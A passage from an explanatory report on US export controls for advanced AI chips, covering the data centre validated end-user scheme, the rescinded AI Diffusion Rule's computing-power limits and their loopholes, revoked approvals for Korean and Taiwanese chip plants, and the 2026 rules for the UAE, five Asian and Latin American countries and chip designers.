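Most home internet connections are much faster than that, so almost any general-purpose connection to the weights would have been too fast.

Operators also had to vet their staff. They had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country. Someone who had worked for a private company headquartered in one of those places could qualify after further checks on any continuing ties. Those checks could have taken a lot of time for operators that recruit engineers internationally.

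BIS borrowed a test for who controlled the operator from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. The operator, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no ties to certain foreign military or intelligence users, including joint research. The operator also had to report shares or debt held by restricted-country companies. BIS exempted holdings below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, if the operator's shares traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or a listed ally. An operator worth $10 billion would therefore have had to report a Chinese company's $1 million shareholding, which is 0.01% of the operator.

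Under the supply-chain rules, an operator had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or specified networking equipment from restricted-country companies. It also had to follow US limits on outbound investment as if it were American. It and its chip supplier had to plan a secure route for each delivery, check the stock on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.

The rules on customers were looser than these ownership and supply rules. An operator needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and its listed allies, or to rent out computing power for such training to companies headquartered outside those countries. BIS did not restrict renting out computing power for inference (running a finished model), as long as the United States did not restrict it at home. The operator was also responsible for preventing use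 by the militaries and intelligence services of embargoed countries, and use for human rights abuses.

Finally, the operator had to account for its chips every February and August, site by site. Suppose a data centre reports 10,000 chips in February. By August it has received 2,000 more, 150 have failed and it has moved 300 to another approved site. It should now have:

10,000 + 2,000 − 150 − 300 = 11,550

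An inspector who finds 11,000 chips has 550 to ask about. This is a better check than auditing a British exporter's paperwork, because the inspector can compare the records with the chips.

### Did any data centre qualify?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has probably not approved any data centres in advance yet. It said in 2024 that it would name each approved data centre, with its locations, in the Export Administration Regulations, but no such approval is publicly known.

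A company that began preparing its application in October 2024 had to deal with new terms in January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted that exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the new rule and until January 2026 to comply with the rest. The Trump administration gave up on the rule in May 2025, but the detailed requirements for data centres were still in the published regulations in August 2026.

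The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" when it repealed the rule in November 2026. This does not fully settle whether BIS approved anyone, because the original data centre scheme predated the rule by three months. But if nobody qualified, there is no record of whether operators would have paid for the required security or whether the checks would have caught a customer using a false name.

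The general programme for China and India appears to have survived the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists only the programme's other version, for data centres, among the rule's deletions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise describes the rule as removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which did not create the general programme. Suppliers can also still ship AI chips to the United Arab Emirates without a licence if every entity in the transaction is named on an approved list.

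However, the general programme has lost members. BIS announced some removals in December 2024, alongside its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and larger companies were removed a year later.

### How Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC lost their status

Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, run large plants in China that depend on American manufacturing equipment. As validated end-users, they could receive listed equipment without a separate licence for each supplier. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on 2 September, removed this status from both companies' Chinese subsidiaries and from Intel's former operation in Dalian, which SK Hynix had bought. The change took effect 120 days later, on 31 December.

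In the notice, BIS wrote that the End-User Review Committee "determined to remove" the three companies. BIS did not allege any breach of the conditions in the passage on the removals.

The notice did not name TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC announced in September 2025 that the US government would end the validated status of its Nanjing plant on the same date. BIS had said it intended to grant the former validated end-users the licences they needed to run their existing plants, but not licences to expand capacity or upgrade the technology.

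Annual licences replaced the standing approvals. Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that the United States had approved shipments of chipmaking equipment to Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants for 2026. TSMC said at the start of January that it had an annual licence for Nanjing and that its suppliers would not need individual licences. The plants therefore kept much of the convenience of the old system, at least for a year.

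The chipmakers lost the ability to plan. A chip plant takes years to pay back its cost, and its managers order equipment long before they need it. With a standing approval, they could at least assume that deliveries would continue unless officials acted to stop them. Deliveries under an annual licence stop unless officials renew it, and officials can reconsider the terms each time.

The companies could hardly have foreseen this from the general direction of US policy either. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the administration relaxed its policy on some advanced chips in January 2026, only weeks after the plants lost their status.

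A standing approval saves a firm from waiting for individual licences, but it gives little protection against a change of policy. The regulation allows BIS to revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an approval, and the September 2025 notice suggests that it can do so even when a company has kept all its commitments. This is a real drawback for honest firms, which have to open their records and sites to American officials in exchange for a benefit that may not last.

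The government could easily withdraw the approval, and losing it would hurt a chip plant, which needs a steady supply of spare parts, servicing and replacement tools. By contrast, if BIS had revoked a data centre operator's status, the operator would have had trouble getting the next generation of chips, but the chips it had already installed would have kept working. The threat of revocation is therefore strongest while an operator is still expanding, and weakens once it has the computing power it wants.

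The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by covering how chips are used after delivery, though BIS still has to find out that their use has changed. The National Law Review explains that a data centre may need new authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts using them to supply restricted-country companies above the threshold.

### Factories and tenants

Vetting a factory is easier mainly because the company that BIS examines is also the one that uses the equipment. The general programme requires that goods be "for use by the validated end user", which is fairly easy to check for an etching machine in a memory-chip plant. The machine is large, it stays in one place for years, and a visiting engineer can see roughly what it does. Misusing it usually means moving it or changing what the plant makes, and both leave traces.

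A cloud data centre can meet every requirement about buildings, guards and owners while the wrong customer uses its chips remotely. The inspector who counted 11,550 chips could confirm that all of them were in their racks, but not who had rented them the week before.

Reports twice a year don't solve this problem. The October 2024 rule called for operators to list their "current customers". Read literally, that would have let an operator leave out of its July report a customer that had rented several thousand chips from February to April. The customer could have finished training its model before BIS had any reason to ask about it. An honest operator might have reported the customer anyway, but BIS would mostly have been relying on the operator's own checks, and advance vetting was supposed to reduce that reliance.

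Like a data centre, TSMC's Nanjing plant serves outside customers, and those customers change. But a contract chipmaker usually spends months on a new design and makes physical products that officials can examine, so it has more time to notice a doubtful customer. Data centres, however, can keep much more detailed records than factories. Their systems can log which account used which machine and for how long, and Supplement No. 10 required operators to log and monitor usage. These logs could make a data centre easier to supervise than a factory if the names on the accounts were reliable and officials saw the records in time.

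A bank or carmaker that runs a data centre of AI chips only for its own staff has no tenants, so it is much more like the memory-chip plant, and vetting it once might work nearly as well. The same could be true of a site with a few tenants on multi-year contracts, if BIS named the tenants in the approval and the operator needed permission before a large new one started work. The 2024 and 2025 schemes took the same basic approach to these sites as to clouds whose customers could change every day.

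## Can small orders be exempted by counting computing power?

Neither BIS nor a bank that wants a few hundred AI chips for its own staff has much reason to go through a full security review. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted such small orders from licensing and set limits, measured in TPP, on how much computing power most countries and companies could receive.

BIS reasoned that training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips over several months, so a buyer with a few hundred could not train one. It had imposed its earlier controls because it was concerned that even a small number of chips could help the armed forces and intelligence services of embargoed countries. BIS kept those controls and added the new limits for the rest of the world.

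### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country, and then relaxed this requirement to different degrees.

Eighteen close allies got the best terms: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these countries or the United States could buy any number of chips without a licence for use in any of the 18. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the embargoed countries.

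Every other country, whether as large as India or as small as Iceland, had the same allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. BIS would generally approve licence applications until a country reached its allocation, and then refuse them. BIS could increase a country's allocation to up to double that amount if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips, but no country had qualified when the rule came out.

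BIS planned to keep a running total for each country by adding up the purchase orders in licence applications. But the allocation applied to the chips installed in a country, so chips that broke or left would no longer count. Purchase orders record only new chips, so BIS would have needed another source to know what to subtract.

Data centres that BIS had approved in advance had separate limits. An operator with a national approval could have up to 633 million TPP in a country at the start of 2025, and the limit rose to 5,064 million in 2027. An operator with a universal approval could place up to 25% of its computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, with no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

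Before rounding, an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which gives these equivalents:

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | Million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume shipment that requires advance notice to BIS | 3.2 | 202 |
| Low-volume exception, per recipient per year | 26.9 | 1,699 |
| Allied buyer whose certificate must go to BIS | 253 | about 16,000 |
| National allocation, 2025–27 | 790 | about 49,900 |
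| National allocation with full government assurances | 1,580 | about 99,800 |
| Nationally approved operator, early 2025 | 633 | about 40,000 |
| Nationally approved operator, 2027 | 5,064 | about 319,900 |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives similar figures of roughly 1,700 high-end chips for the low-volume exception and 50,000 for a national allocation.

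### The exception for allied companies

The licence exception for allies, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, required the company that owned the chips, its headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters all to be in listed countries. A German carmaker could use the exception for a data centre in Spain but not in Brazil, and a Brazilian company could not use it for a data centre in Germany.

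The exception had no upper limit. The buyer signed a one-time certificate, much like the consignee statement under the STA exception, promising not to pass the chips to prohibited users or to companies from outside the listed countries. The buyer also promised not to rent the chips to such companies for training the most advanced closed models without BIS's permission. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS before the first shipment only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP.

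Another exception covered chips on their way through a factory or warehouse, for example a plant in Malaysia that builds them into servers. Without it, chips that soon left the country might have used up its allocation. Companies using this exception had to keep a count of the chips entering and leaving each site and update it at least every six months.

### How small was a small order?

The exception for small orders was called Low Processing Performance. It let a buyer outside Macau and the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence, unless the buyer was a restricted-country company. The exporter had to send the chips directly to their owner, not through a distributor, and the exception did not cover later transfers within the country.

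In H100s, the annual limit was:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699

This is enough to fill 212 eight-chip servers. Such an order would cost tens of millions of dollars, so it is small only compared with the clusters of the leading AI companies.

It was still well short of what those companies use. The rule also controlled the weights of closed AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which Perkins Coie put at roughly double the training of the most advanced models of January 2025. If 1,699 H100s average 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is an assumption, reaching the threshold takes:

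10²⁶ ÷ (1,699 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 149 million seconds, or about 4.7 years

No developer would wait that long. For one buyer acting alone, BIS had therefore set a sensible limit.

It is less clear that the limit made sense for a whole country. Under the regulation, BIS would count only licensed chips towards a country's allocation, so chips sent under the low-volume exception apparently did not count towards it. Thirty buyers could then each have imported the maximum, for a total of 807 million TPP in one year, which is more than their country's allocation for all three years.

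### Five buyers with one owner

Suppose a company in a country that is neither allied nor embargoed wants 8,495 H100s, five times the low-volume limit. Each of its five subsidiaries orders 1,699 chips from a different supplier.

BIS was inconsistent about whether this was allowed. Its introduction to the rule defined the recipient as the entity that owned the chips, which suggests that each subsidiary had its own limit. The regulation defined the recipient as the ultimate parent, so the five subsidiaries shared one limit and could buy only 1,699 chips between them. The regulation is what binds exporters, so a careful lawyer would have told the company to stay within the shared limit.

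But each supplier would see only its own customer's certificate. If the subsidiaries signed in their own names and left out the parent, BIS would receive certificates from five seemingly unrelated buyers. A company that meant to cheat could even use five firms with no recorded connection to it.

The limit also reset every January. If each of the five buyers took its maximum in December and again in January, the company would have 16,990 chips within weeks. Working together at the same 40%, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 172 days instead of 4.7 years. The company would still have to house the chips together and connect them, which takes a large building and a lot of electricity. Somebody might notice, but the exception did not provide for an inspection.

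A buyer could even go over the limit without lying. By signing the certificate in the regulation, it confirmed that it had not yet received 26.9 million TPP that year. A buyer that had received nothing could truthfully sign for 1,500 chips from one supplier and 1,500 from another in the same week, although the second delivery would break the limit. BIS wrote in its introduction that the certificate would also cover the new order, but left this out of the wording it gave buyers to sign.

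The rule also let some owners exceed the ordinary limit. An owner headquartered in the United States or an allied country could count chips against the limit of the company that would operate them. A Dutch firm leasing chips to ten operators could therefore own ten times the ordinary amount. This is reasonable, since the operators use the chips, but a supplier would need to know how much each operator had already received from other owners.

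### A ledger to stop order splitting

Enforcing an annual limit on chips would require a central ledger that every supplier had to consult before shipping. Similarly, a shop's card terminal checks a customer's credit limit with the bank, which has a record of purchases in other shops, rather than relying on the customer's word.

The ledger would need one account for each ultimate parent, linked to all its subsidiaries and updated whenever a subsidiary was bought or sold. For leased chips, it would also need an account for the operator. A supplier would enter the buyer, the chips and their TPP, and the ledger would reserve that amount until the order arrived or was cancelled. Otherwise, two suppliers could ship against the same allowance in the same week. The supplier could be told only whether the order fit within the allowance, so that suppliers did not learn about each other's sales. Foreign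 companies reexporting chips would also have to use the ledger, because the limit covered their shipments.

BIS had already arranged to collect much of this information by email. Exporters had to send it each certificate within 30 days after shipment and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more. Buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the annual limit. But exporters did not have to wait for a reply before shipping, and shipments of up to 202 H100s did not require advance notice. BIS would often have learned that a buyer had exceeded its limit only after the chips arrived.

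A ledger could have been inexpensive to run. BIS estimated that the whole AI Diffusion Rule would add only 800 submissions to its workload, and a modest database could have handled even ten times that number.

Finding out who owns the buyers would be much harder. A ledger can add up five subsidiaries' orders only if it lists them under the same parent. Front companies whose owners have lied about who is behind them would be listed separately, so somebody would still have to investigate buyers before opening their accounts.

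### The rule that nobody enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security never had to solve these problems, because it announced the end of the scheme on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

This only began the legal process of rescission. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the department as having "initiated" a rescission, and the rule's text remained in the regulations. Pillsbury points out that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule, which the department would have had to submit to Congress before it took effect.

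The National Law Review criticized BIS for discarding a working rule before it had a replacement. The replacement took 18 months to arrive, and in the meantime the administration considered a different way to ration chips by quantity.

### The draft of March 2026

According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent the new proposal on 26 February 2026 to the White House office that reviews regulations. BIS had earlier promised "a more streamlined framework" than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS withdrew the proposal on 13 March without publishing it, so its contents are known only from press reports.

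Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes a scheme whose requirements would depend on the size of the planned cluster. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would get a quick review. For a medium-sized cluster, the buyer would need the Commerce Department's authorisation before an exporter could apply for a licence. The buyer would also have to disclose its business and how it used the chips, and admit American inspectors. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would need security assurances from its government and would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

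The broadcaster CNA gives a different account, based on a document that Reuters saw. Foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed government assurances, which Tom's Hardware mentions only for the largest clusters. For 200,000 chips or more, CNA reports that the draft considered requiring either security guarantees or investment, while Tom's Hardware reports that both would be required. Neither account covers orders between 100,000 and 200,000 chips. *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) gives no thresholds. It reports that chip exports anywhere in the world would have required American approval, based partly on agreements between governments and on how much computing power each user wanted.

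If CNA's account is read literally, a small buyer that wanted 500 chips would need its government's help, but under the account in Tom's Hardware it would get a quick review. The articles may be describing different parts of the same document.

Even the quick review would have been stricter than the low-volume exception in one respect, because the government would still have had to approve each order. But it would have covered more computing power. By Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so 1,000 GB300s exceed the exception's limit of 26.9 million TPP.

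BIS had submitted the proposal as a final rule, but a US official told reporters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft". According to CNA, a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to promote American AI while protecting national security. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had said it was discussing how to formalise its approach to chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States.

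Repealing the AI Diffusion Rule ended its exceptions for allied companies and small orders, as Holland & Knight report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The new threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP applies when data centres rent computing power to companies from restricted countries, not to small purchases. No annual allowance for small buyers lasted long enough to show how many people would have abused it.

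### Would a fixed limit have kept working?

An exporter can work out the TPP of an order in a minute. To work out how much computing power the customer will have, the exporter must also know about other purchases by the customer and its affiliates, and any chips the customer rents. A user could rent from five separate owners, each within the low-volume limit, without buying any chips.

BIS understood that total computing power mattered. In the same rule, it tightened an older exception for less sensitive chips going to embargoed countries by requiring exporters to state the computing power of the whole finished cluster and whether outsiders would use it through cloud services. The certificate for small orders did not require either statement, though the small-order exception covered much more powerful chips.

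Unlike a limit on the number of chips, a limit on total TPP doesn't need constant revision as chips get faster, because a buyer whose chips are twice as fast can have only half as many. But TPP does not count improvements in memory or in the connections between chips, which can help a buyer get more useful work from the same nominal computing power.

Counting computing power also fails to account for better algorithms. BIS observed in 2025 that developers of closed models had found ways to get more capability from the same computing resources. If, for illustration, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after two years the low-volume limit of 26.9 million TPP would be enough for work that needed 107.6 million TPP at the start.

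The leading companies' clusters keep growing, as BIS expected when it set the limits for nationally approved data centres. It meant those limits to stay about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. They were to rise eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, while the low-volume limit stayed the same, so a small buyer's yearly allowance would have fallen from about 4% of an approved operator's limit to about 0.5%.

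So a fixed limit would have let buyers do more over time while leaving them further behind the leaders. BIS could safely raise the limit as the leaders' clusters grow if it only wants to preserve an American lead. But to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, such as help with making biological weapons, it would have to lower the limit as algorithms improve. BIS gave both aims as reasons for the rule, and no single schedule for changing the limit could have served both.

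The comparison with the largest clusters matters less for chips that end up in an embargoed country, because BIS considers even small numbers dangerous there. The limit would at least have capped how much each false buyer could obtain. A smuggler who wanted 50,000 H100s in one year would have needed about 30 front companies, each with a plausible reason to spend tens of millions of dollars.

A lower limit would make it harder to split a large order among apparently separate buyers. If BIS had exempted only orders below its advance-notice level, a company that wanted 8,495 H100s would have needed 43 such buyers instead of five. But universities and ordinary businesses that want 500 or 1,000 chips would have had to apply for a licence or seek approval as a data centre.

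## Who can receive advanced chips without an individual licence now?

Since the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, ordinary buyers in countries such as Germany and Japan have not needed a licence for advanced chips in any quantity. According to A&O Shearman, the licence requirement now covers three groups of countries (except some close partners), the United Arab Emirates and the five countries that BIS added in November 2026.

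In December 2026, some recipients in those places can still get chips without an individual licence because BIS has named them on a list, their headquarters are in the United States, or their supplier has notified BIS of a sale of less powerful chips. BIS also approves chip designers, which makes it easier for foundries to ship the chips they make for those designers.

### The approved list for the UAE

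In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which National Law Review describes as generally reserved for close US allies and partners. Other members of this group can receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE, but exempted the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. (The application rules for validated end-users are in a different Supplement No. 8, to part 748.)

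Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, sets out who is on the list:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors and grantees
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries
- G42, an AI and cloud company with headquarters in Abu Dhabi, and its cloud subsidiary Core42

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for only 270 days. Counted from 10 July 2026, when BIS issued the rule, that period ends on 6 April 2027, which matches the date in another article on Mondaq. To stay on the list after that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS. MGX, a third Abu Dhabi company, is not on the list, so its suppliers must still apply for licences, but BIS reviews those applications favourably.

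A shipment qualifies only if the ultimate consignee (the last company to take delivery) and every end user are on the list. The purchaser and any intermediate consignees do not have to be. An unlisted distributor in Dubai can therefore buy 1,000 chips and deliver them to Core42 for Core42's own use. But if Core42 takes delivery of servers that an unlisted bank will run as its own, the supplier needs a licence, even if those servers are in the same building as Core42's own.

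This condition is harder to apply to cloud services. If everyone who rented computing power counted as an end user, the listed cloud companies could hardly serve anyone who was not on the list, which BIS presumably did not intend. Being on the list does not override the EAR's other controls on particular end uses and end users.

The July rule's regulatory text exempted listed recipients only for the less powerful chips in paragraph .b of the control-list entry. For the most powerful chips, BIS said in its introduction to the rule that it would not enforce the licence requirement if the consignee and all end users were on the list. For four months, listed companies buying those chips relied on this statement because the regulation itself did not exempt them. The November rule seems to have closed the gap. Holland & Knight describe it as imposing a licence requirement for the UAE with an exception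 for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

Other UAE companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion, a written answer from BIS on how its rules apply to a particular case. BIS consults the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser during its review, which can take up to 30 days, and then has five more days to tell the company the result. BIS can also limit what an approval covers. For example, the government agencies and the eight American companies may use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception for other controlled goods, but G42 and Core42 may not.

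Suppliers to an unlisted company can still apply for individual licences, and BIS starts from a presumption of approval. The list therefore mainly saves time and gives some certainty.

### American companies in five other countries

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS exempted any company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the supplier reports the shipments every month. It did not draw up a list of approved recipients for these countries.

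A Californian company's subsidiary in Singapore can therefore receive advanced chips without a licence, but a Singaporean bank needs one. A German carmaker's plant in Malaysia also needs one, although the carmaker could buy the same chips for use in Germany without a licence.

Most licence exceptions are closed to recipients in the five countries. Advanced Compute Manufacturing, the exception for chips passing through a factory or warehouse, is still available in some circumstances. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could also go ahead on the old terms if they arrived by 19 December.

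According to National Law Review, the exemption applies where the "ultimate consignee or end user" is American. In the UAE, the consignee and all the end users must qualify. If "or" is meant literally, an American company in Bangkok could take delivery of chips for a Thai end user without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary refers only to chips "destined to" American companies, which could support either reading. A cautious supplier would apply for a licence if any end user was not American.

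### What goes in the monthly report

The supplier must file its report by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the control-list entry, down to the paragraph
- the product's name and stock-keeping number
- its TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

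Suppose an American cloud company receives 10,000 H100s in Malaysia on 30 November 2026 and another 10,000 on 2 December. The supplier has to report the first delivery the next day, but has until 4 January 2027 to report the second. Together the chips have a TPP of:

20,000 × 15,832 ≈ 317 million

That is 40% of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Malaysia for three years. The November rule sets no such limit, and BIS does not have to approve the deliveries.

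The reports give BIS much of the information it would have needed to enforce the old exception for small orders. Because each report names the ultimate parents, BIS can add up what a company's subsidiaries have received from different suppliers. It could notice, for example, that a company with 50 employees had received 5,000 chips. BIS would find out only after delivery, but it could ask about the chips while they were still likely to be there.

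The reports are less useful for tracking chips after delivery. They list product names and quantities but no serial numbers, so an inspector who found 5,000 chips of the right model could not tell from the report whether they were the ones delivered. The supplier also reports each transaction only once, and a buyer who later sells the chips to a smuggler is unlikely to report the sale.

Officials in the receiving countries could help here, but they may know even less than BIS. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his government did not know who was importing the chips. The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies, so that Malaysian officials could record them and watch whether the equipment later left the country. BIS should soon have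 most of that list, because the monthly reports will name the American recipients and licence applications will name the others. Sharing it with Malaysian customs would be an inexpensive way to make later reexports riskier, although BIS might worry about who else would see it.

### Everyone else in the five countries

Suppliers to companies without American headquarters have to apply for individual licences, which BIS reviews case by case. It considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. An application to supply a Singaporean company with excellent records could therefore fail because of the Singaporean government's policies. A data centre operator could face a similar problem under the 2024 scheme.

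The requirement also covers resale within a country, so a Singaporean distributor needs a licence to sell advanced chips to another Singaporean company unless the exemption applies. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, describes shipments stalling while companies worked out what information they needed. Nvidia and other suppliers reportedly paused or reduced deliveries to Singapore, but the government said these reports were unconfirmed. Any new requirement is likely to cause some disruption in its first weeks, so it is too early to tell how much trade the rule will stop permanently.

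The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. Unless it is American, a company planning a data centre in a neighbouring country cannot be sure of receiving later deliveries without a licence.

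### Approved and authorised chip designers

Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled, partly because the earlier warning signs were easy to get around. BIS used to tell foundries to look out for products that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. But BIS (2025) found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled level of performance. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. The foundry's contract might also prevent it from studying the design.

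Along with the presumption, BIS set out two classes of designers that foundries could rely on to describe a chip's performance accurately.

An approved designer is a company that has applied to BIS and passed a review by the End-User Review Committee, which also decides on validated end-users. BIS lists approved designers in Supplement No. 6 to part 740, and Supplement No. 7 has a similar list of companies that package and test chips.

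An authorised designer can qualify without that review. Its headquarters must be in Taiwan or a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5. It cannot be located in Macau or an embargoed country, or have an ultimate parent with headquarters there. It must also agree to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

BIS designed authorised status to become temporary. After a cut-off date, a designer qualifies only if it has also applied to become an approved designer, and it loses authorised status 180 days after applying. The cut-off was originally 13 April 2026, but on 7 April BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies on that day will remain authorised until 29 June 2027.

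The extension was partly meant to give BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add only 20 approved designers, so vetting even a few companies can evidently take a long time. If BIS is still reviewing an application after 180 days, the designer could lose its status even though nobody has found anything wrong.

The November rule made losing that status more serious. Foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to ship certain advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot be authorised, because Israel is outside the eligible country groups. For example, a foundry would need a licence to ship an unapproved Israeli designer's AI chip to a German customer, even if that customer could buy an Nvidia chip without a licence.

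Restrictions on who may receive a chip apply even if its designer is approved. For example, exporting Nvidia's most powerful chips to China still requires a licence, whatever Nvidia's status.

### Giving notice and waiting

An older licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers some less powerful controlled chips and certain chips not meant for data centres. BIS created it in October 2023, mainly for sales to China and other embargoed countries. The exporter notifies BIS of a planned sale 25 days before shipping, and BIS replies whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence.

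This is close to individual licensing, because officials review each sale before the chips leave. The median individual application in Britain also takes about 25 calendar days, so this route is not obviously quicker. The main advantage for an exporter is probably knowing when to expect an answer.

The licence exception Notified Advanced Computing appears to remain in effect after the November rule. Summaries from Holland & Knight, National Law Review and A&O Shearman each list the licence exceptions that BIS removed, and none of them includes it. This is good evidence but not proof, since these summaries can leave out smaller changes. The repeal may have removed the questions about the buyer's cluster that the AI Diffusion Rule had added to this exception.

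### How the routes compare

| Route | Whom BIS vets first | Evidence | How long it lasts | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE approved list | Companies that apply to join | Compliance capabilities and track record | G42 and Core42: to 6 April 2027; others: no stated end | Ordinary export records |
| American headquarters, five countries | Nobody | Location of the recipient's or ultimate parent's headquarters | While the headquarters stay in the United States | Monthly, from the supplier |
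| Approved designer | The designer | Application to the End-User Review Committee | No stated end | None through the foundry |
| Authorised designer | Nobody | Headquarters, ownership and an agreement to share information | After the cut-off, 180 days from applying | From the foundry to BIS |
| Notified Advanced Computing | Each planned sale | The exporter's notification | One sale | Notice 25 days before shipping |

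For American companies in the five countries and for authorised designers, BIS relies on the location of a headquarters instead of a review. This saves a lot of work but may not be as good as a review.

### Does an American headquarters make a company trustworthy?

A company with its headquarters in the US is easier to punish, because US investigators can demand its records and US courts can reach its managers and assets. A large cloud company also has much more to lose from a scandal than a shell company set up in Singapore to place one order. A supplier can check within a minute where a company like Amazon has its headquarters.

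But an American company can still break the rules, as in the case of the software exporter that reached the $140 million resolution over sales to China. Its US headquarters made it easier for the authorities to act but did not prevent the sales.

BIS exempts American companies more broadly in Malaysia than in the UAE. In the UAE it exempted eight American companies by name, so an American bank that wants advanced chips for its Dubai office still needs a licence. In Malaysia, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, the same bank is exempt, and so is a newly founded American company. The monthly reports may explain some of the difference, but it would make more sense to apply the stricter test in the riskier country.

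A company can also move its headquarters. If G42 became a US company, it could keep the same chips, engineers and customers in Abu Dhabi. The United States would gain legal power over it, which is valuable, but would not learn anything new about how well it controls its data centres. A smuggler could set up a parent company in the United States, and a supplier that did not investigate who owned the parent would miss the real owner.

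The location of a data centre owner's headquarters doesn't show who is using the chips remotely, so the November rule's control on computing power for companies from restricted countries still applies to American-run sites.

The test also excludes many companies that would probably pass a proper review. The November rule does not offer Singaporean companies trusted-trader status, although the opinion article in The Business Times argues that those that improve their controls now will have a head start in getting it. A UAE company can apply to join a list, but even the best-run data centre in Singapore needs individual licences as long as its headquarters stay there. BIS could extend the UAE approach to the five countries and keep the monthly reports. Honest local companies would then have a reason to open their records, and BIS would know more about them than it now knows about most exempt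 American ones.

### Approval without published criteria

The quality of a list of approved recipients depends on how well applicants are reviewed. For the UAE, BIS has said it will consider US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. National Law Review objects that BIS has given no guidance on what an applicant must send, beyond referring to its general rules on advisory opinions, which do not cover this kind of request.

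The validated end-user programme is much clearer than the UAE list, because its regulation specifies what an application must contain. The Defense and Energy Departments also take part in its decisions, whereas BIS has to consult only the State Department and the national security adviser on the UAE list.

Leaving the criteria open has some advantages. A company that wants to divert chips could study a detailed checklist and arrange its paperwork to match. BIS may also receive only a few applications a year from the UAE, so officials can ask each applicant for whatever seems relevant. Detailed criteria also do not guarantee approvals, as the 2025 data centre scheme suggests.

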